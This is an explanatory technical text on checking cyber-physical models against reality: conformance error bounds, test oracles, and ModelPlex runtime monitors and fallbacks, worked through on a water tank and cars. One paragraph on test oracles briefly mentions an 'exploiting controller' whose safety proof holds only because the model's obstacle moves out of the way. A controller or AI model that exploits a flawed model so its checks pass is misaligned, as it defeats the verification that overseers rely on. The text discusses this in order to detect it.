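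The 99 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 100 cycles the engineer might have recorded, and this set may have been unusually mild. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff give a second formula that accounts for this. If a single bound is fitted to n independent runs, the confidence that at most a share q of future runs will break it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With n = 100 and q = 0.03, the engineer can be about 95 per cent confident that at least 97 per cent of future cycles will stay within the bound.

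The sample size is the number of independent runs. If the engineer records 100 cycles in one afternoon with the same sticky valve, all 100 may share the same error and provide little more evidence than one cycle.

The calculation is invalid if the environment changes. Suppose the pressure in the supply pipe rises after the tests, and a valve setting that used to give 0.2 litres per second now gives 0.3. After two seconds the level is 0.2 litres above the prediction, five times the fitted bound. The new cycles are not exchangeable with the old ones, so the 99 per cent figure no longer applies, and the old data provide no replacement for it.

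### Worst-case bounds and statistical bounds

The largest excess measured in 100 cycles is a statistical bound, not a worst-case one. A worst-case bound needs a reason why larger values can't occur in any cycle, such as the limited capacity of the tank's pipe.

Conformal prediction lets the engineer choose the failure rate in advance. In the simplest version, the engineer sorts the 100 excesses and, for a target of 90 per cent, takes the 91st smallest. The next cycle stays below this value with a probability of at least 91/101. If the value is 0.025, the controller can fill the tank a little faster than with 0.04, but about one cycle in ten will exceed the bound. Taking the largest excess is the most cautious setting of the same method.

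Like the shuffling argument, conformal prediction doesn't assume that errors follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve, but it does assume that they are exchangeable. A dL proof that relies on a 90 per cent bound supports only a 90 per cent claim about the next cycle.

A model usually has several bounds, and fitting them all to the same data weakens the result. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff compute the smallest error sets that contain every recorded run. If the sets depend on d fitted numbers and n runs, the average probability that a new run fits is at least

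```
1 − d/(n + 1)
```

When d numbers are fitted to n runs, at most d of the runs determine the result, meaning that removing any one of them would change it. A new run can violate the model only if it would have been one of these runs had it been included in the fit. If all n + 1 runs are in random order, the chance of this is at most d/(n + 1). With 100 runs, fitting three bounds instead of one lowers the guaranteed probability that a new run fits the model from about 99 to 97 per cent.

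These formulas were tested on a simulated pendulum that was 5 per cent longer than its model. With 500 runs and five fitted numbers, the formulas give near certainty that at least 95 per cent of new runs fit. Raising that share to 98 per cent takes about 1,160 runs. The guarantees held in the experiments, as expected, because a simulator can draw every run from the same distribution.

The new method was also compared with split conformal calibration, which fits the shape of the error sets on some runs and their size on the rest. For the quadrotor, this left only 12 of the 200 runs to set the size. The two methods guarantee about the same average coverage, but results based on 12 runs vary more. In all 50 repetitions, the new method covered at least 90 per cent of unseen runs, while the split method fell below 90 per cent in up to 12 of the repetitions.

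The evidence from real hardware is weaker. On recordings of a KUKA industrial robot, about 98 per cent of unseen cases fitted the model, slightly more than the guaranteed 97 per cent. But each case was a half-second window cut at random from one of 34 recorded movements, and the unseen windows came from the same movements. The result therefore applies to other windows from these movements, and the robot could behave differently in a new movement or with a heavier load.

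### Eight brakings and a software update

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) checks a model of a car brake against eight test-bench runs. In each run, the brake slowed the equivalent of a car from 100 km/h at the same commanded pressure, but the disc was cold or hot, dry or wet, and in one case corroded after several days of storage. No single set of exact parameters predicted all the runs well. The researchers then fitted six error bounds to six of the runs, and the resulting model's range of predictions also contained the measurements from the other two.

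This is encouraging, but the statistical guarantee is very weak. With d = 6 and n = 6, the formula gives 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent. The researchers also chose the eight conditions deliberately instead of drawing them from everyday driving, so exchangeability is doubtful. They write that useful guarantees would need considerably more runs, with varying commands. None of the eight runs covered driving at 180 km/h or with worn pads.

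The researchers then changed the software by doubling one gain of the pressure controller, and recorded a ninth run. The pressure built up faster, and for part of the time between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the measurements fell outside the old model's bounds. An automatic update widened the bounds until they enclosed the new run, which nearly tripled the bound on the braking torque error. Because the researchers fitted the updated model to the ninth run, its agreement with that run doesn't show whether it would fit a tenth. They say that no statistical guarantee is possible after a change until enough new measurements exist, and suggest widening the bounds by engineering judgment in the meantime.

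One of their results is that if each component conforms to its own model, the assembled system conforms to the assembled model, even when components feed back into each other. A supplier can therefore test a hydraulic unit before the car exists, much as the component contracts of Müller and colleagues allow separate proofs. The statistical version of this result requires the component to receive the same kind of inputs on the bench as in the car. It also counts the fitted numbers of all components together. The brake model has 18 bounds for the hydraulics and 3 for the friction, all fitted to eight runs. With these values the formula gives a negative number, so there is no statistical guarantee.

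### Grading test runs with a proved model

Engineers testing a machine need an oracle, the software testers' term for a way to decide whether a run went well. The obvious oracle for the tank is whether it overflowed. A proved model gives a stricter one, because engineers can also use it to check whether the theorem covers the decisions and movements in the run.

Take the tank with error bounds once more, with m = 1, ε = 2, a sensor error of up to 0.05 litres, an inflow of up to 1.1 times the chosen flow, and a clock that is up to 2 per cent slow. For a reading xs, the model permits a flow of at most (0.95 − xs) · 0.98/2.2. During a cycle with a positive flow f, the reading may rise by at most 2.2·f/0.98, plus 0.1 for the sensor error at both ends. An engineer can apply both checks to a log of full cycles:

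| Reading | Flow chosen | Next reading | Flow permitted? | Rise permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.74 | yes (limit 0.29) | yes (limit 0.55) |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.88 | yes (limit 0.29) | no (rose 0.58) |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 | no (limit 0.16) | yes (limit 0.55) |

The tank did not overflow in any of the three cycles, so a test that checks only for overflow passes all of them. The stricter test, which compares each cycle with the model, finds two different faults. In the second cycle, the controller acted as the model allows, but the water level changed in a way the model rules out, so the equations or the bounds are wrong. In the third cycle, the controller chose a flow that the proof does not cover, so the control software is wrong, and only luck or slack in the bounds prevented an overflow.

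Mitsch and Platzer generate such checks automatically from the model, together with a proof that the checks are correct. The checks are mainly meant for monitoring during operation, but one that compares two readings works just as well on a recording. Aerts, Mousavi and Reniers (2015) built a prototype that automates more of the testing by generating test cases from a hybrid model, running them and analysing whether the results conform to the model. They tried it on a DC-DC boost converter, a circuit that raises a voltage.

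The oracle can also evaluate simulated runs, which are easy to produce by the thousand. These runs test the control software, but they don't test the model's physics if the simulator uses the same equations.

Checking test runs against the model before deployment also helps catch the exploiting controller of Selvaraj and colleagues, whose proof works only because the obstacle in the model moves out of the way. On the road, a runtime monitor raises the alarm too late, but a late alarm does no harm on a test track with a foam obstacle. The log shows an obstacle at 1 metre where the model requires at least 1.44, so the engineer learns that the model is wrong about obstacles. This check works only if the engineer thinks to include a stationary obstacle in the tests.

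Tests that try to break a model and tests that support a probability need separate sets of runs. To try to break the model, the engineer should pick the most awkward cases, such as a full tank, a worn valve or a wet road. The formulas for run 101 require runs drawn in the same way as those in operation. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff point out that if the engineer designs the runs specially, the guarantee holds only for future runs designed in the same way.

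### After a failed test

If the model fails some of the checks, the engineer can widen the error bound, but this makes the machine more cautious and may rule out a proof. The engineer can also improve the equations, which usually requires a new proof, or keep the model and use the machine only under the conditions where the model passed.

The safety of this last choice depends on what controls the condition. Suppose the tank fits its model only at flows up to 0.2 litres per second, because the valve becomes erratic above that. The engineer can add f ≤ 0.2 to the controller's test. The controller can always meet this limit, and the old proof still covers the modified controller because it covers any more cautious one.

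If a car's braking fits the model on dry roads but not on wet ones, the engineer can add "the road is dry" to the precondition, and the theorem remains true. But then somebody has to check the road before every drive, and it may become wet during the drive.

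## How does a runtime monitor check that a system still fits its model?

Tests done in the morning may no longer apply if the road gets wet during a drive, so some checking has to continue while the machine runs. ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer published in 2014 and extended in 2016, does this with runtime monitors, small programs that read the same sensors as the controller and sit between the controller and the actuators. In every control cycle, a monitor compares the measurements and the controller's decision with the verified model. If they don't fit the model, a fallback takes over, such as draining the tank or braking the car.

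Runtime monitoring is a smaller task than validating the model for every run, because a monitor only has to check the current run while it happens.

### Why the obvious checks come too late

The simplest monitor would check the safety condition itself. For the tank, it would raise an alarm when the sensor reads more than 1 litre, but by then the tank has already overflowed.

A monitor that checks the loop invariant can also raise the alarm too late. For the tank, the invariant is the same condition as before, so nothing improves. For the car, it is v² ≤ 2b(c − x), which holds as long as the car can still stop before the obstacle. Suppose the car drives at 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s², and the obstacle is 41 metres ahead. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so the invariant holds. The controller now accelerates at 2 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. The car then needs 40.8 metres and has 39.0, so the invariant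 fails and the monitor raises an alarm. Even if the car brakes at once, it hits the obstacle at about 4.3 m/s.

The mistake was the decision to accelerate. For ε = 0.1, the verified controller allows acceleration only when the gap is at least 42.8 metres. A monitor that checks the decision against the model rejects it at 41 metres, while the car can still stop.

Checking the invariant also does little to show whether the machine behaves like the model. Suppose a worn valve lets an extra 0.05 litres per second into a nearly empty tank. The level stays between 0 and 1 for some time, so a monitor that checks only the invariant raises no alarm. A monitor that compares the level with the model's prediction can raise an alarm at the next reading, long before the tank is full.

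Platzer goes through the rest of the safety formula A → [(ctrl; plant)*] S in the same way. The precondition A is easy to monitor if the sensors can measure it, and the machine should not start if A is violated. A monitor can check each control decision and override a bad one. The physical plant has no source code to inspect, so the monitor can only compare its observed behavior with the equations.

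### One run that explains two measurements

ModelPlex compares pairs of states. A state here consists of the measured values of all variables that the program changes, which for the tank are the flow f, the level x and the clock t. Let x, f and t stand for the earlier values and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ for the later ones. The two measurements fit the model if the model has a run from the earlier state to the later one, and a diamond formula expresses exactly this:

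```
⟨tank⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)
```

One run is enough because the model does not fix the flow or the length of each cycle, so the monitor only has to establish that some combination of the two explains the measurements.

The safety theorem covers every run of the model, including the one that explains the measurements, so the later state is safe if the earlier state was a permitted starting state. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on a safety model for self-driving cars, describes this as the later state inheriting the safety proof.

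*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) gives an example with the equation x′ = x² + x. Starting from 2, x only rises, and it reaches 3 after about 0.12 time units, so measuring 2 and then 3 fits the model, but measuring 2 and then 1 does not.

A processor can't readily evaluate the diamond formula while the tank is running. The formula contains a loop, a free choice and a differential equation, so the processor would have to search for a run of the model that matches the measured values. ModelPlex avoids this search by using a proof, in advance, to turn the formula into plain arithmetic on those values. The processor then evaluates only the arithmetic while the tank runs.

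The arithmetic formula only has to imply the diamond formula, not be equivalent to it. A stricter formula may cause false alarms by rejecting some measurements that fit the model, but it never accepts measurements that don't.

### Deriving the tank's monitor

Mitsch and Platzer work through the derivation for the water tank. It starts from the diamond formula with the whole program written out:

```
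⟨( t := 0; f := *; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε);
   { t′ = 1, x′ = f & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0 } )*⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)
```

1. *The loop.* If one pass through the loop explains the measurements, then some number of passes does. The star can therefore go, and the monitor checks one cycle at a time. This makes it stricter. If it misses a reading and two cycles pass between its measurements, it will usually raise an alarm.
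2. *The free choice.* The instruction `f := *` becomes "there is a flow f such that".
3. *The test.* The axiom for tests turns ⟨?Q⟩P into Q ∧ P. The test was an assumption in the safety proof, but here it becomes a condition that the monitor has to check.
4. *The differential equation.* After T seconds the clock shows T and the level is x + f·T. There has to be a duration T for which these values match the later measurement, and the evolution domain has to hold at every instant s along the way:

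```
there are f and T ≥ 0 such that
     −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε
  ∧  x + f·s ≥ 0 and s ≤ ε  for every s from 0 to T
  ∧  f = f⁺  ∧  x + f·T = x⁺  ∧  T = t⁺
```

5. *The unknowns.* The last line fixes both of them. The flow has to be f⁺ and the duration has to be t⁺, so the monitor can use the measured values and doesn't have to search.
6. *The instants in between.* A level that changes at a constant rate is lowest either at the start or at the end. Checking both ends is enough.

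What remains is the tank's monitor:

```
−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε  ∧  x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺  ∧  x ≥ 0  ∧  x⁺ ≥ 0  ∧  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε
```

Each condition comes from a particular part of the program. The examples in the last column use m = 1 and ε = 2, and all but the third start from a level of 0.5.

| Condition | Part of the program | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε | `f := *` and the test after it | the controller picks 0.3, but the limit is 0.25 |
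| x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ | `x′ = f` and `t′ = 1` | after 2 s at a flow of 0.2, the level is 0.95 instead of 0.9 |
| x ≥ 0 | evolution domain, at the start of the motion | the earlier reading is −0.1 because of a faulty sensor |
| x⁺ ≥ 0 | evolution domain, at the end of the motion | the later reading is −0.1 |
| 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε | `t := 0`, `t′ = 1` and the domain `t ≤ ε` | the controller runs again only after 2.5 s |

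Mitsch and Platzer point out two easy mistakes in reading these conditions off the program without a proof. One is to turn the instruction `t := 0` into the condition t⁺ = 0, which would reject every cycle that takes any time. The other is to check x ≥ 0 only at the end of the motion, although the evolution domain must also hold at the start.

An alarm doesn't always mean danger. A flow of 0.3 starting at a level of 0.5 can raise an alarm, but it is harmless if it lasts only one second. Draining the tank can also raise an alarm. Suppose the level is 0.5, the flow is −0.5, and the controller runs again after two seconds. The real tank is empty after one second and stays empty, so the sensor reads 0, but the equation predicts −0.5. The model has no such two-second cycle, because its motion has to stop when the tank is empty.

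The condition x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ is also too exact for a real tank. Mitsch and Platzer note that monitors for ideal models are likely to trigger the fallback rather often, so they also derive monitors from models with error bounds. For example, if the level's rate of change may differ from f by up to δ, the condition becomes

```
x + (f⁺ − δ)·t⁺  ≤  x⁺  ≤  x + (f⁺ + δ)·t⁺
```

With δ = 0.05, any level from 0.8 to 1.0 passes, so the reading of 0.95 in the table is no longer a violation. But the engineer can't loosen the monitor without also proving the safety theorem for a model with the same tolerance. In that model the flow limit is lower, at (m − x)/ε − δ. Measurement error is a separate problem, because it means the monitor never has the true level.

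The monitor also assumes that everything in the model or the safety condition that it doesn't measure stays constant. An engineer who is unsure whether a constant such as ε stays fixed can add it to the monitored variables, and the monitor will then check that it doesn't change. Quantities that appear in neither the model nor the safety condition, such as the water temperature, may change freely.

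### A proof that ends at runtime

KeYmaera X does this derivation automatically. It starts with the diamond formula and applies dL's axioms until only arithmetic is left. It drops the parts that are true for all values, and the parts it can't prove become the monitor.

The proof attempt is expected to fail, because not every pair of measurements fits the model. *Slow Down, Move Over* describes the monitor as finishing the proof at runtime by substituting the measured values. If the monitor accepts a cycle, the proof is complete for that cycle.

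Mitsch (2018) points out in *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover* that most of the heavy computation can be done before the system runs. Deciding whether an arithmetic formula holds for all real numbers can take doubly exponential time, while evaluating it for given numbers takes time proportional to its length. The processor still rounds during evaluation, but interval arithmetic keeps rounding errors from making a violation pass the check.

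Mitsch and Platzer also proved that an algorithm can always produce the monitors for models that meet three conditions. The controller and the plant must not contain further loops, the differential equations must have solutions that the prover can use, and any disturbance must be added to the equations and have a constant bound.

### Before and after each decision

The tank's monitor above is a model monitor, which compares the last two measured states. ModelPlex also produces two monitors that check a decision before it takes effect.

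| Monitor | When it runs | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | at the start of a cycle, before the controller runs | the previous measured state with the current one |
| Controller monitor | after the controller decides, before the command reaches the actuators | the decision with the choices that the model allows |
| Prediction monitor | at the same point as the controller monitor | the decision with every state that the machine could reach before the next check |

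By Theorem 1 in the 2016 paper, the current state is safe if the system started in a state that satisfies the precondition and every pair of consecutive measurements since then has passed the model monitor. Each accepted pair corresponds to a run of the model, and the proof joins these runs into a single run from the start to the present, which the safety theorem covers.

On its own this guarantee is modest, because the sensor already shows whether the tank has overflowed. The monitor is useful because it detects departures from the model while the level is still safe. A corollary shows that the loop invariant also holds, which the other two theorems require. Mitsch and Platzer recommend revising the model if violations are frequent.

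**Controller monitor.** This monitor leaves out the plant, since in dL a differential equation may run for zero seconds. Its formula covers one run of the controller and requires the evolution domain to hold afterwards. For the tank this gives

```
−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε  ∧  t⁺ = 0  ∧  x ≥ 0
```

Theorem 2 assumes that the invariant holds before the controller's decision. If the controller monitor accepts the decision, then the verified controller could have made it, the invariant still holds, and the plant model has a run from the resulting state. The last guarantee is weak because a run of zero seconds counts. In the tutorial's flawed cruise control, for example, the controller always accelerates and the plant model cannot run past the set speed. At exactly the set speed, the controller monitor accepts further acceleration. The model monitor raises an alarm in the next cycle, when the car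 is already too fast.

A rejected decision does no harm because it never reaches the valve or the brakes. The monitor replaces it with a default action that the engineers have proved safe. The controller itself therefore needs no proof, so it can be hand-tuned code or a program that learns. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses ModelPlex monitors for learning systems. Platzer limits the claim to "perfect environments", because the controller monitor doesn't check whether the water or the car then moves as the equations predict.

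The Simplex architecture from the 1990s already switched from an experimental controller to a reliable one when something went wrong. According to Platzer, ModelPlex differs by deriving the switching condition from the verified model, with a proof that the condition is correct, and by checking the physics as well as the controller.

**Prediction monitor.** The model monitor may discover a deviation only after it has done damage. The prediction monitor therefore looks ahead to the next check. It uses a second plant model, in which the real motion may deviate from the equation by up to δ:

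```
disturbed plant:  t := 0; { t′ = 1, f − δ ≤ x′ ≤ f + δ & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0 }
prediction:       ⟨ctrl⟩ ( f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε ∧ [disturbed plant] (0 ≤ x ≤ m) )
```

The diamond requires at least one run of the controller that produces the decision, and the box inside it requires every possible physical motion to be safe.

In the worst case, the tank's level rises at f⁺ + δ for the full ε seconds, so the prediction monitor requires f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ. At a level of 0.5 litres with δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.20 litres per second. The controller monitor would accept a flow of 0.22, but the prediction monitor rejects it because the tank would hold 1.04 litres after two seconds of the worst disturbance. When the tank is full, the controller has to drain at 0.05 litres per second or more to make room for water that may leak in.

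By Theorem 3, if the invariant holds at the start of the cycle and the monitor accepts the decision, the invariant holds in every state that the disturbed plant can reach within ε seconds. Even if the next reading deviates from the ideal model, the tank is still safe, and the fallback can start from a state inside the invariant.

This guarantee depends on two numbers that the monitor can't check in advance:

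- *The deviation stays within δ.* If the controller picks a flow of 0.20 at a level of 0.5 and the real disturbance is 0.2 instead of 0.05, the level reaches 1.3 litres after two seconds.
- *The next check comes within ε seconds.* If the disturbance is 0.05 as assumed but the next check comes after three seconds, the level reaches 1.25 litres.

In both cases the monitor accepts the decision, and the model monitor raises an alarm only after the tank has overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer state both assumptions.

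The safety proof uses the ideal plant equations, and only the monitor uses the disturbed ones. This makes the disturbance easier to handle, because the monitor has to cover only one cycle ahead, while a safety proof that included the disturbance would have to cover any number of cycles. However, Theorem 3 covers only the time until the next check, so the fallback must handle any disturbance that continues after that.

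In 2014, Mitsch and Platzer did not include the evolution domain in the controller monitor, and their theorem about the prediction monitor relied on a separate controller monitor check. The 2016 version puts both the evolution domain and the controller check into the prediction monitor's formula, so engineers who use the prediction monitor don't have to run the controller monitor separately.

### The tank in a simulation

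Mitsch and Platzer tested a model monitor and a controller monitor on a simulated water tank with m = 1. The controller ran every two seconds, and the fallback drained the tank.

At t = 4 seconds, the controller commanded an inflow above the limit for the current level. The controller monitor rejected the command before it took effect, and the fallback drained the tank for one cycle. The tank then ran normally until t = 12.

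From t = 12 to t = 14, the simulation let in an extra 1/20 of a litre per second. The controller monitor could not detect this because it checks only the chosen flow, which was within the limit. At t = 14 the level was 0.1 litres higher than the equation predicted, so the model monitor raised an alarm and the fallback drained the tank again. The level never exceeded the maximum.

Each monitor detected something that the other would have missed or found later. The model monitor alone would have detected the unsafe command issued at t = 4 one cycle later, after the water had flowed in.

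Mitsch and Platzer attribute the good outcome at t = 14 to the small disturbance, but the flow the controller had chosen also mattered. If it had used the full permitted flow at t = 12, the level would have reached 1.1 litres by t = 14, and the tank would have overflowed before the model monitor ran again. A prediction monitor with δ = 1/20 would have prevented this by lowering the flow limit by 0.05 litres per second, but the simulation didn't include one. This is a single simulated run with a disturbance the researchers chose, so it shows how the monitors work but not how often they would succeed on a real tank.

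### How large the monitors are

Mitsch and Platzer also generated monitors for models that they and others had verified earlier. They measured a monitor's size by the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in its formula. The times are averages over 20 runs on a 2.4 GHz processor.

| Model | Controller monitor from KeYmaera X | Time to generate it | Controller monitor from the older prover |
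|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 12 operators | 0.3 s | 20 operators |
| Cruise control | 78 operators | 3.3 s | 84 operators |
| Ground robot | 108 operators | 23.4 s | 121 operators |
| Speed limit control | 163 operators | 2.1 s | 2,452 operators |

A processor can evaluate formulas of this size in a tiny fraction of a control cycle. Engineers generate the formulas only once, before deployment, so the time that takes hardly matters either.

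KeYmaera X generated the monitors without manual steps and proved each one correct. The older prover, KeYmaera, needed Mathematica to simplify its monitors. That simplification is not verified, so KeYmaera had to recheck the result, which took more than 1,000 seconds each for the cruise control and the robot.

There are far fewer results for the other two monitors. KeYmaera X produced a model monitor only for the water tank (58 operators). The older prover also produced model monitors for the cruise control (1,111 operators) and the speed limit control (19,850 operators). Neither tool produced one for the robot, whose equations of motion have no simple solution.

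Prediction monitors give the most useful guarantee, and the theory covers many models, but in 2016 the only one that existed was for the water tank, the simplest example. That monitor has 43 operators. Mitsch and Platzer made it with the older prover because KeYmaera X did not yet support the differential inequalities it needs, and they did 31 of the 135 proof steps by hand.

The developers have since made the monitors easier to use:

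- Version 4.7, from June 2019, generates monitors in the programming language C that report which part of the check failed, according to KeYmaera X's *Older News*. For the tank, an engineer could then tell a flow above the limit from a late controller run.
- Version 4.9.1, which KeYmaera X (2020) describes, improved the code for quantitative monitors, whose result is a number instead of a plain yes or no.
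- Version 4.9.6, from October 2021, can export monitors to Python, as the release notes of KeYmaera X record.

*KeYmaeraX component* describes a generator that turns models of systems with several parts into C code. The generator uses ModelPlex monitors to connect controllers from outside the model, so a supplier's controller could run in a verified system without its own proof.

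## When do the monitor and its fallback fail?

The tank's model monitor requires the new level to equal x + f⁺·t⁺ exactly, and on a real tank the readings fail this test in nearly every cycle. Suppose m = 1 and ε = 2 as before, and the sensor is off by up to 0.05 litres. The controller picks a flow of 0.15, and the true level rises from 0.50 to 0.80 in two seconds, as the equation predicts. But the sensor reads 0.53 and then 0.78. The monitor computes 0.83 from the first reading, so it raises an alarm and drains the tank, although the tank is working correctly.

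### Some true level has to explain the readings

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, loosen the check without giving up the theorem. Their monitor accepts two readings if some true level within the sensor's error explains both of them. As in the earlier tank with a bad sensor, xs is the reading and u is the largest possible error. Each cycle now ends with a new reading, and the test t = ε makes every cycle last exactly ε seconds, as their method requires:

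```
ctrl:   t := 0; f := *; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − xs − 3u)/ε)
plant:  { t′ = 1, x′ = f & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0 }; ?(t = ε)
sense:  xs := *; ?(x − u ≤ xs ≤ x + u)
```

The monitor condition is the usual diamond formula with two changes. It starts from any level x near the first reading, and it leaves the true level out of the comparison at the end, because nobody measured it:

```
there is an x with xs − u ≤ x ≤ xs + u such that
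     ⟨ctrl; plant; sense⟩ (xs = xs⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)
```

For the tank this comes down to simple arithmetic (leaving aside the conditions for an empty tank):

```
−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − xs − 3u)/ε  ∧  |xs⁺ − (xs + f⁺·t⁺)| ≤ 2u  ∧  t⁺ = ε
```

The tolerance is 2u because each reading may be off by up to u. In the example, any second reading from 0.73 to 0.93 passes, so 0.78 no longer raises an alarm.

The safety theorem, Theorem 4 in the 2018 paper, guarantees that the true level satisfies the invariant after every cycle the monitor accepts, provided three conditions hold. Every reading must be within u of the true level. At the start, every level within u of the reading must satisfy the invariant. An offline proof must also show that if this holds before a cycle, it also holds for the next reading. Mitsch and Platzer call a controller with this property contraction-safe.

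If we consider only overflow, the third condition accounts for the 3u in the flow limit. The true level may be u above the current reading, the next reading may be u above the next true level, and every level up to u above that next reading must be at most m. At a reading of 0.5, the flow limit is therefore 0.175 litres per second instead of 0.25, and above a reading of 0.85 the controller has to drain.

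The monitor can't determine which of the levels near the reading is the true one, but this doesn't matter because the offline proof shows that all of them are safe.

### What the tolerance lets through

A tolerance of 0.1 litres per cycle can let a persistent fault go undetected. Suppose both valves are shut but 0.05 litres per second leak in, the same disturbance that triggered the exact monitor in the simulated tank. The level rises by 0.1 litres per cycle, which is exactly the tolerance 2u, so the tolerant monitor accepts it every time.

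Mitsch and Platzer calculate that after n accepted cycles, the true level may differ from the model's prediction by up to 2u·(n + 1). For u = 0.05, this is 0.2 litres after one cycle and 1.1 litres after ten, which is more than the tank holds.

The leak doesn't make this tank overflow, because the controller takes a reading every cycle and starts draining in time. But nobody learns that the valve is broken. If the leak then doubles while the tank is nearly full, the tank may overflow before the next reading.

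Their remedy is to remember earlier readings. The monitor keeps an interval in which the true level must lie, moves it by the flow the model predicts, and then cuts it down to what the new reading allows. With the valves shut and the leak of 0.05 litres per second, this happens:

| Time | Reading | Levels this reading allows | Levels all readings allow | Monitor without memory | Monitor with memory |
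|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.35 | | |
| 2 s | 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.45 | only 0.35 | accepts | accepts |
| 4 s | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 | none | accepts | alarm |

Theorem 5 gives the same safety guarantee for this monitor, provided that the interval never gets wider. But small errors now also add up. If the valve lets in a harmless extra 0.001 litres per second, the monitor will raise an alarm within four minutes. To avoid this, the engineer has to include the valve's error in the model. Mitsch and Platzer treat such errors like sensor noise. The monitor accepts a cycle if some actual flow, within a bound of the chosen one, could have produced the result.

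In simulations with random sensor errors, 94 per cent of the steps that the water tank monitor accepted were valid, and it accepted 93 per cent of the valid steps. With perfect sensors it made no mistakes. For the train model, the figures with noisy sensors were 100 and 98 per cent. Noise can therefore make the monitor reject valid steps and accept a few invalid ones, which is why the controller needs its extra margin.

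Noise also makes the formulas longer, because KeYmaera X has to eliminate the quantifier in "there is some true level" before the monitor can run. The tank's monitor grew from 19 operators to 100. The ground robot had no model monitor in 2016. It now has one because the 2018 method checks only the conditions that the safety proof used, not the robot's exact path. With sensor noise, that monitor has 10,980 operators, partly because the simplification step ran out of time.

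### A fallback proved safe in the wrong model

The fallback is reliable when the controller monitor rejects a decision, because the decision has not yet affected the physical system. It is less reliable after an alarm from the model monitor, because the water or the car has just moved in a way that the model rules out, and the proof that the fallback is safe relies on that same model. Mitsch and Platzer have a recovery theorem for this case, but it assumes that the fallback takes over in the last state before the deviation and that the system follows the model from then on. In practice, the monitor detects the deviation one reading later, and the system may well continue to deviate from the model.

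For example, suppose a car is driving on ice at 20 m/s, 42.8 metres from an obstacle. Its model assumes it can brake at 5 m/s², but the ice allows only 2 m/s². If the car never accelerates at more than 2 m/s², it moves as the model predicts until it has to brake. The monitor raises an alarm only then, and the fallback is to brake, so the car hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s.

The leaking tank's fallback, by contrast, still works. It opens the drain, which removes water much faster than the leak adds it and doesn't depend on the faulty inlet valve. Whether a fallback works after a violation depends largely on whether it relies on the part of the model that turned out to be wrong.

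The prediction monitor makes the fallback more likely to succeed, because after a deviation of at most δ the fallback still starts from a state inside the invariant. This one-cycle guarantee extends to later cycles if the fallback's commands pass the prediction monitor from every state in the invariant, because the theorem then applies again in each cycle.

The tank meets this condition, because with δ = 0.05 a full tank has to drain at 0.05 litres per second or more, and the fallback drains at 1. The car doesn't meet it. If v = 20, b = 5 and an obstacle is exactly 40 metres ahead, the invariant v² ≤ 2b(c − x) just holds. With δ = 0.5, the brakes may deliver only 4.5 m/s², and the car then needs 44.4 metres to stop. The prediction monitor therefore rejects even full braking, which is the best choice available. The engineer has to prove the invariant for the weaker brakes, v² ≤ 2(b − δ)(c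 − x), so that the car never gets this close.

Once the deviation exceeds δ, only the best effort that Mitsch and Platzer describe remains, but the guarantee can return after an alarm. The model monitor's theorem needs an unbroken series of accepted readings, but a new series can begin in any state that satisfies the precondition, which for the tank means any level between 0 and m. If the cause has gone away, the theorem applies again from the next cycle. If the valve is still leaking, the next reading raises another alarm, and the tank stays safe but ends up permanently empty and of little use.

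### Keeping several models

A machine that keeps violating its model needs a different one, and it may have no time to wait for a new proof. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Nathan Fulton and Platzer prepare for this by giving the machine several models from the beginning, each with its own safety proof and its own monitors. Their subject is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and collecting rewards. In every cycle, the program does three things:

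1. It removes every model whose model monitor rejects the last change of state.
2. It collects the actions that the controller monitors of all remaining models accept.
3. It lets the learning algorithm choose one of these actions.

Suppose the engineer doesn't know how much water the tank's inlet valve really delivers. Three candidate models assume that the real inflow is 1, 1.25 or 1.5 times the chosen flow. The level is 0.4, and ε is 2 seconds:

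| Real inflow in the model | Highest safe flow | Predicted level after 2 s at a flow of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × chosen flow | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1.25 × chosen flow | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 × chosen flow | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The controller may use a flow of at most 0.2, because any larger flow is unsafe in at least one of the three models. If the level is then 0.80, the monitors remove the second and third models, and the next limit is (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1. It would be 0.067 if all three models remained. The limits therefore become less conservative as the monitors rule out models.

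The safety theorem assumes that one of the candidate models is right, meaning that its plant allows every real movement, but nobody has to know which one. The right model's monitor accepts every real change of state, so the program never removes that model. Every action therefore has to satisfy that model's controller monitor, and its safety proof covers everything that happens.

The theorem gives no protection if all the candidate models are wrong. Suppose the valve delivers twice the chosen flow. At a flow of 0.2 the level goes from 0.4 to 1.2, and the tank overflows before any reading has refuted a model. The next reading then rules out all three models. With no models left, every action is vacuously "safe in all remaining models", so the algorithm as Fulton and Platzer print it would allow any flow. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that one candidate is right, but an engineer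 who builds such a machine should add a fallback for it.

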